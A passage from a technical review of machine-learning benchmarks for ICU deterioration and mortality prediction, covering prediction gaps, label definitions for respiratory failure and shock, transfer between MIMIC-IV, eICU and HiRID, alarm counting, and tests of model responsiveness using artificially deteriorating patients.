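The invented woman with pneumonia, who goes onto a ventilator at hour 14 and receives norepinephrine at hour 20, remains a positive case in both shock tasks and in the hour-4 ARF task. She drops out of the hour-12 ARF task because her ventilation starts two hours after the prediction.

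Her case also shows a drawback of the gap. At hour 12 nobody knows that she will need a ventilator at hour 14, so a system in clinical use would score her along with everyone else, and an alert would be correct but late. Excluding patients like her gives a cleaner test of advance warning, but the test cohort no longer matches the patients in the unit. Another option is to keep such patients and report how much notice the alerts gave.

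The limits on length of stay are harder to defend because they bring back exclusions based on later events, a kind of exclusion the 2020 redesign had removed.

Comparing METRE's scores with the earlier ones doesn't isolate the effect of the gap, because the database, the variables and the limits on length of stay changed too. For ARF at hour 4, the LSTM's AUROC was 0.827 in the 2020 study and 0.768 in METRE, which fits the idea that the gap removes the easiest cases. But for shock at hour 4, the LSTM's AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.838.

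### Counting back from the outcome

Some researchers choose the prediction time by counting back from the event, for instance by taking the data available 24 hours before each patient died or went home. This inflates the score even when the study includes a gap. Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018) measured how much in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*. They used 49,909 adult admissions from MIMIC-III, of which 5,244 ended in death, and trained a simple linear model on summaries of the 12 hours before each prediction.

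Counting back 24 hours from death or discharge in both the training and the test data gave an AUROC of 0.963. This task is easy because a patient who will go home tomorrow usually has near-normal readings, while one who will die tomorrow is usually very ill. At hour 12 of the admission, the same two patients might look much alike. A hospital could not run such a model as tested, because it would need to know the time of death or discharge to know when to make the prediction, and even a gap as long as 24 hours does not correct this.

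Sherman and colleagues did the same for low blood potassium, counting back 12 hours from each test. They then built realistic test sets, in which prediction times depended only on the time of admission.

| Outcome | Counting back in training and testing | Counting back in training, realistic test | Training from admission, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.963 | 0.831 | 0.882 |
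| Low potassium | 0.897 | 0.740 | 0.829 |

Counting back from the outcome thus produced both a misleading score and a worse model. A model trained on the last day before death or discharge learns to tell patients near death from those nearly ready to leave, which helps little with the patients in between.

Another of their experiments is relevant to the tasks with a single prediction at hour 4 or 12. They trained one model only on data from hour 12 of the admission and another on data from throughout the stay, then tested both on repeated predictions until the end of the admission. The first had an AUROC of 0.821 and the second 0.882. A model trained at one fixed hour may therefore be less accurate at later hours, which matters for a unit that wants alerts all day.

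### Exchanging models between Boston and eICU

METRE's models meet Sherman and colleagues' basic requirement because they all predict at a fixed time after ICU admission. Liao and Voldman trained four types of model on each database and ran them on the other without adjustment. The table gives AUROCs for the LSTM. The paper reports eICU's own scores only as differences, so the fourth column is calculated from those.

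| Task | MIMIC-IV patients, trained on MIMIC-IV | MIMIC-IV patients, trained on eICU | eICU patients, trained on eICU | eICU patients, trained on MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARF, hour 4 | 0.768 | 0.704 | 0.981 | 0.894 |
| ARF, hour 12 | 0.741 | 0.682 | 0.960 | 0.828 |
| Shock, hour 4 | 0.838 | 0.749 | 0.789 | 0.722 |
| Shock, hour 12 | 0.797 | 0.751 | 0.791 | 0.706 |
| Death, hour 48 | 0.869 | 0.830 | 0.845 | 0.824 |

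There are two ways to measure a loss from this table. Liao and Voldman compare a model's score in the new database with its score in the database it was trained on. By that measure, the LSTM for death loses 0.045 when it moves from Boston to eICU and 0.015 in the other direction. The LSTM for ARF at hour 4 loses 0.277 when it moves from eICU to Boston but gains 0.126 when it moves from Boston to eICU. A model can hardly improve by moving to unfamiliar hospitals, so eICU's patients must be easier to rank under this label.

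For a hospital deciding whether to import a model, the more useful comparison is with a model trained on its own patients. The imported LSTM is worse than the local one on every task, by 0.02 to 0.04 for death, 0.05 to 0.09 for shock and 0.06 to 0.13 for ARF. The comparison is inexact because Liao and Voldman tested imported models on the whole database and local ones on a fifth of it. For shock, the random forest transferred better than the LSTM, losing about 0.04 in both directions. The losses for death are close to the average of 0.037 that Rockenschaub and colleagues found in their review.

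A model's score can also fall partly because the patients are different. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) compared ordinary external validation with a test on only the outside patients who resembled the development patients, and the two methods led to different assessments of the same models. A poor score at a new hospital may therefore mean that its patients are harder to rank, rather than that the model has learned something false.

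### Why respiratory failure transfers so badly

METRE's eICU scores for ARF are suspiciously high. Its LSTM reached an AUROC of 0.981 and its random forest 0.989. The 2020 LSTM had an AUROC of 0.833 at hour 4 without any gap, which should be an easier task.

The cohort sizes suggest that the label does not mean the same thing in the two databases.

| | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in METRE's default cohort | 38,766 | 126,448 |
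| Left for ARF, hour 4 | 9,713 (25%) | 97,067 (77%) |
| Left for ARF, hour 12 | 8,594 | 95,927 |
| Left for shock, hour 4 | 27,232 (70%) | 110,406 (87%) |
| Left for shock, hour 12 | 26,546 | 108,953 |

By METRE's rules, three quarters of the Boston (MIMIC-IV) patients had gone onto a ventilator by hour 10, compared with less than a quarter of the eICU patients. Everyone in these cohorts stayed at least 24 hours, so the difference between the hour-4 and hour-12 rows is the number of patients whose event began between hours 10 and 18. For ARF, that is 1,119 patients in MIMIC-IV, or 11.5% of the hour-4 cohort, and 1,140 in eICU, or 1.2%. For shock, it is 2.5% and 1.3%. Real differences between hospitals are unlikely to explain the tenfold gap for ARF.

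Liao and Voldman suggest that the ARF label may depend on local practice and on how completely each hospital records ventilation. Incomplete records could also explain the high eICU scores. If METRE's data kept the hospitals without ventilation records, which Tang and colleagues excluded, all patients at those hospitals would count as negative. A model could then score well by recognising a hospital from its pattern of missing measurements, which would not help it predict ARF in Boston.

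When the Boston LSTM for ARF at hour 4 was tested on eICU, its AUROC rose from 0.768 to 0.894, but its AUPR fell from 0.639 to 0.383. The lower event rate in eICU would be expected to reduce AUPR.

Labels based mainly on measured values, such as blood oxygen or lactate, seem to transfer better to other hospitals. *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2024) harmonised ICU data from the United States, Europe and China and tested hourly predictions of circulatory failure within 8 hours and respiratory failure within 24 hours. The table gives AUROCs for gradient boosting, the best model in these four comparisons.

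| Outcome and test patients | Trained on the same database | Trained on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, MIMIC-IV | 0.811 | 0.785 |
| Respiratory failure, eICU | 0.836 | 0.814 |
| Circulatory failure, MIMIC-IV | 0.956 | 0.945 |
| Circulatory failure, eICU | 0.960 | 0.950 |

Performance on respiratory failure fell by less than 0.03 here, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for METRE's imported LSTM between the same two databases. Besides using a different label, these models predict every hour and use other inputs, so the label may not account for all of the improvement.

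The study also trained models on all the databases except the one used for testing. Gradient boosting's score then fell by 0.02 to 0.04 for respiratory failure and 0.01 to 0.02 for circulatory failure on eICU, a Swiss database and a Dutch one. Adding more hospitals did not always help. On eICU's respiratory failure task, a model trained on MIMIC-IV alone scored 0.814, compared with 0.804 for the one trained on all the databases except eICU.

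### Moving forward in time

A hospital that trains a model on its own patients avoids these problems at first, but its practices and software will change while the model is in use. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) obtained restricted access to the true admission years in MIMIC-III, so they could train on earlier patients and test on later ones.

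They took 21,877 first ICU stays of at least 36 hours and used the first 24 hours of data to predict death in the ICU, which leaves a gap of at least 12 hours before any death. For each test year from 2003 to 2012, they trained on all the previous years. These years include the 2008 switch from CareVue to MetaVision, which gave every measurement a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045.

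Nestor and colleagues prepared the data in several ways. In the raw version, each of 181 codes is a separate variable, so the variables used by a model trained on data from before 2008 are empty in MetaVision records. In the clinical version, they grouped the codes by hand into 68 concepts, such as heart rate or glucose, and converted them to common units. The table gives the average AUROC over the test years and the largest fall from the first test year to any later one. GRU-D is a recurrent network designed for data with many missing values.

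| Model | Average, raw codes | Average, clinical groups | Largest fall, raw codes | Largest fall, clinical groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With raw codes, most models did not recover quickly even when the training data began to include MetaVision patients. GRU-D started to improve after about two years. Automatic methods did less well than grouping codes by hand. Matching codes by their written descriptions helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but not the other two models. A standard statistical method for compressing the inputs did worse than the raw codes.

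Most of the fall of 0.29 thus came from poor data handling rather than changes in medicine, and careful mapping prevents most of it. FIDDLE does not do this mapping, so a model built with it would presumably fail in the same way if its hospital changed record systems. The 2020 study used only MetaVision patients, so it would not have revealed this problem.

Nestor and colleagues also measured how far the usual random split of patients overstates performance. For the random forest with raw codes, a random split gave an AUROC of 0.82, while the average over true future years was 0.76. With clinical groups, the figures were 0.86 and 0.85. So if a team maps its variables well, a random split only slightly overstates how well the model ranks patients by risk of death.

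The same may not hold for respiratory failure and shock, which the study did not cover. Their labels are based on treatment, so they change if doctors ventilate patients earlier or later or give different drugs, whereas death meant the same thing in 2003 and 2012. The study also reports only AUROC, not calibration.

### How much the choice of model matters

In *Yet Another ICU Benchmark*, Van de Water and colleagues (2023) built a common framework for several ICU databases so that researchers could change one part of a study and hold the rest fixed. They found that the choice of database, cohort definition and data preparation strongly affect performance, often more than the type of model does.

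One of their comparisons resembles a test of the gap. They predicted death in the ICU for stays longer than 24 hours and again for stays longer than 30 hours. The longer cutoff removes everyone who died or left in the six hours after a prediction at hour 24. Unlike METRE's rule, it also removes patients who recovered and went to a ward. They also compared different definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail.

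METRE's results for death fit the general finding. Its four types of model had AUROCs within 0.009 of each other on MIMIC-IV (0.867 to 0.876), whereas testing them on eICU lowered the AUROCs by 0.045 to 0.066. For shock at hour 4, however, the type of model made a large difference, with AUROCs of 0.763 for logistic regression and 0.880 for the random forest.

A model's measured performance can vary considerably with the cohort. In *SepsisLens*, Ou and Li (2026) trained and tested the same network separately on four cohorts to predict the onset of sepsis within six hours. The AUROC was 0.939 on MIMIC-IV, 0.948 on eICU, 0.973 at a private hospital and about 0.99 on MIMIC-III, where almost none of the alerts were false. Ou and Li describe the MIMIC-III result as "unusually high discrimination, suggesting a cohort effect under this event definition", and warn that it is not evidence that the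 model is ready for use.

The team's caution is justified because MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same hospital and overlap in time, so a different patient population is unlikely to explain the gap in scores. The gap more likely comes from how the team's sepsis definition interacts with the older records. For example, the recorded onset may tend to follow an easily recognised chart entry. If the team had tested only on MIMIC-III, the score would have looked like a major advance.

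### What a model learns from the timing of measurements

The masks in the 2019 benchmark let a model use the timing of measurements as a clue to risk, but each hospital has its own measuring routines. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, tested whether this information still helps prediction in other groups of patients. The task was to predict at hour 48 whether a patient would die in hospital. Pike trained models on 7,762 MetaVision patients from MIMIC-III and tested them on 21,682 Boston patients from 2013 or later and on 43,878 patients from 204 eICU hospitals.

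The simplest of the three main models used mostly the latest value of each variable. The second added summaries of how the values had changed over the two days, and the third also included when and how often staff had taken the measurements.

| Information in the model | AUROC, later Boston patients | AUROC, eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Plus changes over time | 0.870 | 0.819 |
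| Plus timing of measurements | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Including changes over time improved the model's predictions in both Boston and eICU. It made the predicted risks more accurate in 91% of the 79 eICU hospitals with enough patients and deaths for a separate comparison. Including the timing of measurements helped in Boston but gave no clear benefit in eICU, where it improved the predictions in only 57% of those hospitals.

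The benefit did carry over when Pike trained the models on eICU. The timing of measurements improved predictions both in eICU hospitals left out of the training and in Boston, even with the training set cut to 7,762 patients. Pike suggests that a model trained on many hospitals learns what frequent measurement means in general, while one trained only in Boston learns local habits of measurement. eICU differs from MIMIC in other ways too, so this remains a hypothesis, but it counts against training a model on a single hospital's records for use elsewhere.

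Models that use timing are also more sensitive to missing data. When Pike deleted the last 12 hours of measurements, as might happen if a data feed failed, the model with timing information lost much more accuracy than the one without. Retraining it on records with similar deletions restored its advantage but made it less accurate on complete records.

Pike is one of the few studies to report calibration on later patients and at other hospitals. The model with changes over time had a calibration slope of 1.28 on later Boston patients and 1.15 on eICU. The ideal slope is 1, and a higher value means that the model predicted high risks too low and low risks too high. A hospital can correct this with its own data, but good calibration at one hospital does not guarantee good calibration at the next. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026)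 found in six groups of surgical patients that calibration at a new centre worsened as its patients and outcomes differed more from those in the training data.

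## Defining failure by measurements and counting alarms

Most of the tasks so far date respiratory failure and shock from the start of a treatment. Researchers can instead date them from measured values, such as blood oxygen or lactate, which tends to rise when tissues get too little oxygen. The main public example is *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* (Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2021), which defines prediction tasks on HiRID, a database of 33,905 admissions to intensive care at Bern University Hospital in Switzerland between 2008 and 2016. HiRID appeared alongside circEWS, an early-warning score for circulatory failure by Hyland and colleagues.

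MIMIC-III records most bedside values about once an hour, while Bern's monitors stored them every two minutes. In the benchmark's two failure tasks, a model therefore gives a new risk score every five minutes for up to seven days. The label is positive if failure begins within the next 12 hours. The model makes no prediction while a patient is in failure.

### The Swiss definitions

A patient is in circulatory failure at a given moment if lactate is above 2 mmol/l and either mean arterial pressure is below 65 mmHg or the patient is receiving any dose of a drug that supports the circulation. Each condition must hold for at least two thirds of a two-hour window centred on that moment. The rule includes the drugs because they can hide a low pressure. The seven drugs include milrinone and dobutamine, which mainly strengthen the heartbeat.

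This label is therefore only partly based on measurements. Suppose a man has a lactate of 3 and a mean pressure of 70 all morning, and a nurse starts norepinephrine at noon. Under this label, his circulatory failure begins around noon, although neither value has changed. The label also applies to many patients who arrive from heart surgery on such a drug with a slightly raised lactate. Heart and blood-vessel surgery accounts for 24% of HiRID admissions.

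A patient counts as having respiratory failure if the ratio of blood oxygen to inhaled oxygen (PaO2/FiO2) is below 300 mmHg for at least two thirds of the next two hours. If staff regularly record a ventilated patient's positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP), it must also be above 4. Yèche and colleagues delete most episodes shorter than four hours and join episodes separated by a short recovery.

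| | Circulatory failure | Respiratory failure |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions with at least one episode | 26% | 83% |
| Share of time spent in failure | 7% | 62% |
| Median time to first episode | 1.9 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Median length of an episode | 2.9 hours | 9.5 hours |
| Share of predictions that are positive | 1.4% | 8.6% |

By this definition, most patients in the unit have respiratory failure most of the time. The threshold of 300 marks mild failure, and a little extra oxygen can lower a patient's ratio below it. Yèche and colleagues convert an oxygen flow of two litres a minute to an inhaled fraction of 34%. At that flow, a patient with a healthy oxygen pressure of 95 mmHg has a ratio of 95 / 0.34 = 279 and counts as failing. About 45% of the patients came to the unit after surgery, when staff often give some oxygen routinely.

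### One patient ventilated for surgery and one who declines a ventilator

The two kinds of label can contradict each other. A man with healthy lungs might have a planned operation on his third day in the ICU and come back on a ventilator. An older woman whose lungs are failing might have declined ventilation. If she is breathing six litres of oxygen a minute through a mask, equivalent to 54% oxygen in the Swiss conversion table, and her oxygen pressure is 65 mmHg, her ratio is 65 / 0.54 = 120.

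| Patient | Label from ventilation | Label from a ratio below 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Man after surgery, ratio 400 | Positive | Negative |
| The same man, if his ratio were 280 | Positive | Positive |
| Woman who declines a ventilator, ratio 120 | Negative | Positive |

For an alert about failing lungs, the treatment-based label is wrong for both the man in the first row and the woman. The 2020 models also learned to predict a lower risk for patients with a do-not-resuscitate order, and training on the ratio should avoid this. The treatment-based label still suits an alert meant only to prepare staff for intubation, since the woman should not trigger that alert.

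Treatments at least have recorded start times. Measured values are closer to the illness itself, but they depend on somebody having taken the measurement.

### When nobody orders the test

An exact PaO2/FiO2 ratio requires an arterial blood sample and a known oxygen fraction. The Bern records often lack one or both at a given moment, so the benchmark's code estimates the missing values.

The code takes the oxygen pressure from a blood sample if there is one from the last 30 minutes. Otherwise it estimates the pressure from the saturation reading of a finger or ear sensor. The estimate is poor at high saturations, where saturation barely rises as the pressure climbs, so an error of one percentage point in the reading can change the estimate a lot. If there has been no saturation reading for 24 hours, the code assumes 98%.

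If the patient is on a ventilator, the code takes the oxygen fraction from the ventilator's reading. For patients on a mask, it looks for an oxygen flow recorded in the last 12 hours and converts it with a fixed table. If it finds none, it uses 21%, the fraction in room air. Suppose the woman's nurse recorded the six litres 13 hours ago and has not changed the flow since. With no more recent entry, her ratio becomes 65 / 0.21 = 310, and she no longer counts as failing, though her lungs are no better.

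Lactate has a similar problem because it comes only from blood tests. The code carries the last result forward, so a patient with one raised value can keep meeting the lactate condition until the next test. A patient with very low blood pressure and no lactate test presumably counts as stable. Staff order lactate tests when they suspect trouble, so lactate also makes the label depend on their judgement, though less directly than vasopressors do.

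Patients can also drop out of the data. The benchmark has no label for any moment without a heart rate reading in the surrounding 15 minutes, because the patient is probably off the monitor. If the woman chose comfort care and her nurse disconnected the monitor, her last hours would not count.

The definitions also use information from the future. Whether a patient is in circulatory failure at noon depends on values up to 1 p.m., and for respiratory failure it depends on values up to 2 p.m. A short recovery counts as continued failure if the patient soon gets worse again. The benchmark leaves out predictions made during failure, so it selects some of the moments to score using information that was not yet available at the bedside. The effect is much smaller than in the 2019 tasks, where the selection used data from up to 48 hours ahead, but a live system would have to determine whether a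 patient was already failing from the data available at the time.

### Scores for a prediction every five minutes

Yèche and colleagues compared simple models with deep networks, which could use all the data from a patient's stay up to the moment of prediction. Logistic regression and one version of gradient boosting used only the current values. A second version of gradient boosting also used each variable's past minimum, maximum and mean, and how often staff had measured it.

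| Model | Circulatory AUROC | Circulatory AUPR | Respiratory AUROC | Respiratory AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.969 | 0.356 | 0.913 | 0.493 |
| LSTM | 0.966 | 0.364 | 0.923 | 0.516 |
| Transformer | 0.976 | 0.421 | 0.927 | 0.537 |
| Gradient boosting, current values | 0.977 | 0.435 | 0.928 | 0.542 |
| Gradient boosting, with history | 0.977 | 0.439 | 0.931 | 0.557 |

The AUROCs for circulatory failure are among the highest in this field, in large part because three quarters of admissions have no episode and supply a huge number of easy negative predictions. The AUPR of 0.439 is about 31 times the chance level, but it means that precision averages only 44% across the possible levels of sensitivity.

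Patient history added little to performance. Gradient boosting with current values alone beat every neural network tested, and the Transformer did as well with only the last hour of data as with the full history. This is probably because the labels are thresholds on values already in the model's input. A patient with a lactate of 2.5 and a mean pressure of 67, for example, would meet the definition of circulatory failure after a small drop in pressure. A model can therefore score well by measuring how close each patient is to the threshold, which a nurse can also see on the monitor.

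Later work on the same tasks narrowed the gap between networks and gradient boosting. In *On the Importance of Step-wise Embeddings for Heterogeneous Clinical Time-Series*, Kuznetsova, Pace and colleagues (2023) changed how a network processes the measurements at each time step before it looks for patterns over time. Using a simple linear layer for this step, their networks had AUPRs of 0.391 for circulatory failure and 0.605 for respiratory failure, against 0.388 and 0.604 for gradient boosting. But the benchmark paper reports 0.439 and 0.557 for gradient boosting on what should be the same two tasks. These differences of about 0.05 are more than twice gradient boosting's lead over the Transformer in the table. The data preparation or the labels probably changed between versions, so a new result needs a baseline run on the same version of the code.

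The Bern team also had to split patients at random because the public database no longer contains the real admission dates. Hyland and colleagues had trained on earlier patients and tested on later ones, which Yèche and colleagues consider more clinically relevant.

### From predictions to alarms

Staff would want to know how many episodes of failure the system catches, how early it catches them, and how often it gives false alarms. Answering these questions requires counting episodes and alarms, because a score for five-minute predictions does not directly describe what staff would experience.

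Suppose a man's circulatory failure begins at hour 30. The label is positive for the 12 hours before that, which include 144 predictions. One model flags him continuously from hour 24, so it gets half of the 144 right and gives six hours' notice. Another model flags him only once, at hour 18, so it gets less than 1% right but gives 12 hours' notice. The first model is far better on sensitivity per prediction, the two are equal on the share of episodes caught, and the second is better on lead time.

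A third model might flag this man at all 144 steps but never flag a second man with the same course. It would get half of the predictions right, like the first model, but catch only one of the two episodes.

A working system also needs a rule for repeats, so that it doesn't sound the same alarm every five minutes. Usually, the system is silenced for a fixed time after each alarm. The man whom the first model flags continuously for six hours is one example. Another is a woman who stays stable for a day but whose score crosses the threshold 12 times, a little over two hours apart, for a single five-minute step each time.

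| Silence after an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 12 | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| Two hours | 3 | 12 | 20% |

The model is the same in every row. Silencing reduces the total from 84 alarms to 15, which helps the staff, but it mostly removes repeats of correct alarms. A precision figure therefore means little unless the paper states the silencing rule. The number of false alarms per patient-day is easier to interpret. Under all three rules there are 12 false alarms in 54 hours of observation, or 5.3 per patient-day, which would be about 107 a day in a unit with twenty such patients.

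Silencing can also delay warnings. If the man had set off a brief false alarm just before hour 18, a system with a two-hour silence would have suppressed the flag at hour 18. The second model flags him only once, so it would then have missed the episode.

When a model can raise an alarm every five minutes, as in the Swiss study, each percentage point in the false-positive rate adds about 2.9 false alarms per stable patient-day before silencing, or about 58 a day in a twenty-bed unit.

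The possible warning also seems shorter than the 12-hour horizon implies. The circulatory test set has about 2.96 million predictions, of which some 41,000 (1.4%) are positive. If 26% of the roughly 5,100 test patients have an episode, those patients average about 32 positive predictions each, covering less than three hours. The same calculation gives about two hours for respiratory failure. Many patients are in failure on arrival or soon after, so no system could warn of their first episode 12 hours ahead.

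Some of the later episodes are easy to predict. Among patients with more than one episode of circulatory failure, the median gap between episodes is 3.3 hours. A model that flags everyone who has just recovered would be right much of the time, but the staff treating those patients already know they are unstable. Episode counts would be more informative if researchers reported first episodes separately.

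### Shock in four definitions

Researchers still have not agreed on a definition. Yang, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Clin-JEPA*, used MIMIC-IV and removed drugs from the circulatory rule, requiring a mean pressure below 65 and a lactate above 2. They treat an hour in which only one of these holds as unknown. Peng, Hobley and colleagues (2026), in *Actionwave*, kept a treatment-based label, which is whether a patient who is not on a vasopressor starts one within six hours. Malhotra, Devadiga and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Predictive Applications in the Intensive Care Units*, used the shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure, and called 0.7 or more abnormal.

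The table applies all four definitions to one invented patient whose lactate is 3 throughout. At hour 19 he has a heart rate of 110, a systolic pressure of 88 and a mean pressure of 62. Staff then start norepinephrine, and by hour 22 the three values are 105, 100 and 70.

| Definition | Hour 19, before the drug | Hour 22, on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Yèche and colleagues | In failure | In failure |
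| Yang and colleagues | In failure | Unknown |
| Peng and colleagues | Positive: the drug starts within six hours | Excluded: already on the drug |
| Malhotra and colleagues | Abnormal (1.25) | Abnormal (1.05) |

Under the first two definitions, the failure has already begun by hour 19, so a model has nothing left to predict. In the *Actionwave* task, a warning at hour 19 still counts, and it is easy to give because the patient's low pressure is already visible. A model could earn much of its score on that task from such patients.

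### The same patients with different labels

*Clin-JEPA* allows the most direct comparison between the two kinds of label because Yang, Arora and their team predicted both in patients from the same hospital. Their main interest was a new model in which a large language model converts each hour of the record, written as text, into a list of numbers, and a second network predicts how those numbers will change. For comparison, they also trained simpler models on each of 34 outcomes. The table gives their results for logistic regression.

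| Outcome | Test predictions | Share positive | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circulatory failure within 8 hours | 21,726 | 3.6% | 0.933 | 0.610 |
| First vasopressor within 8 hours | 17,021 | 1.6% | 0.710 | 0.050 |
| First vasopressor within 24 hours | 17,021 | 4.0% | 0.730 | 0.097 |
| Respiratory failure within 24 hours | 13,059 | 8.1% | 0.802 | 0.335 |
| Invasive ventilation within 24 hours | 24,372 | 7.3% | 0.823 | 0.210 |

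The AUROC for circulatory trouble is 0.933 with the measurement-based label and 0.710 with the treatment-based one, using the same type of model, inputs and horizon. When the new model uses only past data, the gap is smaller but in the same direction, 0.895 against 0.796. Part of the gap arises because measurements are already close to the threshold, as in the Swiss tasks. Gradient boosting, which can use the latest lactate or pressure directly, also did better than the new model on circulatory and respiratory failure.

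Leaving out unclear hours probably raises the score as well. A negative label requires at least one hour in the horizon when both pressure and lactate are normal. This excludes patients who hover around one threshold for the whole period, who would be among the hardest to classify. A score of 0.933 on the clearer cases does not show how often a system would sound an alarm for the excluded patients.

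For respiratory failure, the measurement-based label shows no such advantage in AUROC. Yang and colleagues set the threshold at a ratio below 100 mmHg and looked only at hours when the patient was receiving oxygen or other breathing support. The woman who declined a ventilator would not count as failing because her ratio was 120, although that is far below the Swiss threshold.

The share of positive predictions, 8.1%, is close to the Swiss figure of 8.6%, but the two describe different patients. In Bern, 62% of the time already counts as failure and is excluded, so the 8.6% concerns relatively healthy patients who may soon need a modest amount of oxygen. The 8.1% concerns patients already on support who may become severely ill, and it covers a horizon twice as long.

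Only the *Clin-JEPA* scores based on past data alone are relevant to a bedside alert. The highest reported scores would not hold at the bedside, because they come from a version that also simulates the hours ahead using the treatments staff actually gave in those hours. When the task is to predict a vasopressor, those treatments can include the vasopressor itself. The simulated values are also zero for any hour after the record ends, which may reveal that a stay is about to finish. Adding the simulation raised the AUPR for death in the ICU within 24 hours from 0.272 to 0.604. The paper states that the simulation receives no outcome or length of stay, but the zeros could convey some of the same information.

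### Waveforms and notes as early signs

Peng and colleagues tested whether the raw signals from bedside monitors could reveal deterioration that the hourly chart misses. Their MIMIC-III data cover 9,772 ICU stays and include the heart's electrical activity, arterial pressure and breathing, sampled 125 times a second. In the main comparison, a model receives the last five minutes of these signals. Its eight tasks include predicting a new vasopressor and predicting an increase in breathing support. Breathing support includes high-flow oxygen as well as ventilation, so the woman who refused a ventilator would count if she accepted high-flow oxygen.

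The signals alone ranked patients only a little better than chance. Averaged over the eight tasks, the best of the standard networks had an AUROC of about 0.61. Models that used the ordinary records instead of the signals reached 0.632, and the best combination of the two reached 0.622. But when the team adapted its models to MIMIC-IV, the waveforms did better than the records for circulatory deterioration, as one would expect if changes in the pressure signal come before the drug.

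Longer recordings helped with some tasks, but not always in a way that suits alarms. For predicting an increase in breathing support, extending the recording from 10 to 60 minutes raised the AUROC from 0.575 to 0.593, but it also raised the average calibration error from 0.226 to 0.279. A unit that acts at a fixed level of predicted risk could therefore be worse off with the 60-minute model, even though that model ranks patients better.

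Malhotra and colleagues looked for early signs in doctors' notes. They took MIMIC-III patients whose shock index had been normal for at least 24 hours and asked whether it would become abnormal for more than 30 minutes the next day. From 17,294 stays, this left 355 patients whose index remained normal and 87 whose index did not. They sensibly masked words such as "shock" and the names of several vasopressors in the notes, to keep the model from simply finding the diagnosis or the treatment.

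The index is an imprecise marker of shock. A heart rate of 84 and a systolic pressure of 120 give exactly 0.7, and many people with those values are well. Pain, fever or anxiety can push the index over the threshold without circulatory failure.

The main result is a recall, or sensitivity, of 80.5% for a random forest that used GatorTron, a language model trained on clinical text. This figure is a weighted average over both groups of patients, which equals the share of all patients the model classifies correctly. Because 355 of the 442 patients stayed normal, a program that labeled every patient "normal" would score 80.3%.

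The paper also reports a weighted specificity of 0.25, which can be used to calculate the model's accuracy for each group. If the test patients had the same proportions of the two groups as the full cohort, the model correctly identified about 98% of the patients who stayed normal but would have raised an alarm for only about 7% of those who became abnormal.

Logistic regression on Word2Vec and Doc2Vec, which represent words and documents as lists of numbers, is an older and much smaller method, but it ranked patients better, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.68 for the best classifier with GatorTron. The older method looks worse on the headline measure, weighted recall, where it reached only 56%. By the same calculation, it flagged about 93% of the patients who became abnormal and 53% of those who did not, so about three in ten of its alarms were right.

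## Testing mortality models on artificially deteriorating patients

A test set of real patients contains few examples of any one emergency, so a model can have a high AUROC and still miss, for example, nearly everyone with very low blood sugar. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) used artificial patients to look for such failures. They trained standard models on the 48-hour mortality benchmark and on a similar set of 30,681 eICU stays. They then took the records of a few survivors with unremarkable readings, changed the vital signs to dangerous values, and checked whether the predicted risk of death rose. They call this reaction responsiveness.

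A model "recognises" a dangerous case if its predicted risk exceeds a threshold, which is 0.22 for the three main MIMIC-III models. The team chose the threshold on validation patients to balance missed deaths against false alerts. *Methodologies for Systematic Evaluation and Targeted Mitigation of Deficiencies* (Pias, 2025), the dissertation that grew out of this work, reports that on real patients one MIMIC-III model flagged 57% of those who died and raised no alert for 88.7% of those who survived.

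### Making an artificial patient

The simplest method changes one vital sign in a surviving patient's record and leaves the rest alone. For systolic blood pressure, a program steps through the range up to 350 mmHg, one unit at a time. At each level, it replaces the patient's real readings with 48 random values close to that level, one for each hour. This produces 350 artificial patients from one survivor.

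Another method changes several vital signs together. In the largest test, the program changes six (systolic and diastolic pressure, glucose, breathing rate, heart rate and temperature), drawing their values either all from dangerously high ranges or all from dangerously low ones.

Gradient ascent uses the trained LSTM to decide what to change. Because the network is a mathematical formula, a program can calculate how its predicted risk would respond to a slight change in any reading. The program then moves the reading a small step in the direction that raises the risk, and repeats:

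new value = old value + α × (change in predicted risk per unit change in the value)

Here α sets the step size. In one case, 170 steps lowered a patient's systolic pressure from 126 to 68. In another, 218 steps raised the breathing rate from 20 to 42. These patients get worse over the two days, whereas the other methods hold a value steady.

| What changes | Survivors used | Artificial patients |
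|---|---|---|
| One vital sign | 5 | 7,075 |
| Two vital signs | 5 | 42,500 |
| Six vital signs | 5 | 126,950 |
| Coma score | 5 | 970 |
| One or three vital signs, by gradient ascent | 3 | 12 |

The total is 177,507.

### One dangerous vital sign

On the single-variable cases, logistic regression gave the correct answer 37.7% of the time, the LSTM 37.8% and the channel-wise LSTM 22.4%. These figures overstate how well the models detect danger, because they also count correct answers for harmless values. Of the 250 diastolic pressures tested, 59 (23.6%) lie between the two dangerous ranges. All three models scored exactly 23.6% on these 250 cases, so they evidently raised no warning for any patient, including those with a dangerous pressure.

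The table compares the models with a program that never raises an alert, whose score follows from the ranges.

| Vital sign | Dangerous range | Never alerting | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | up to 10, or 24 and over | 13% | 59.0% | 64.7% | 13.0% |
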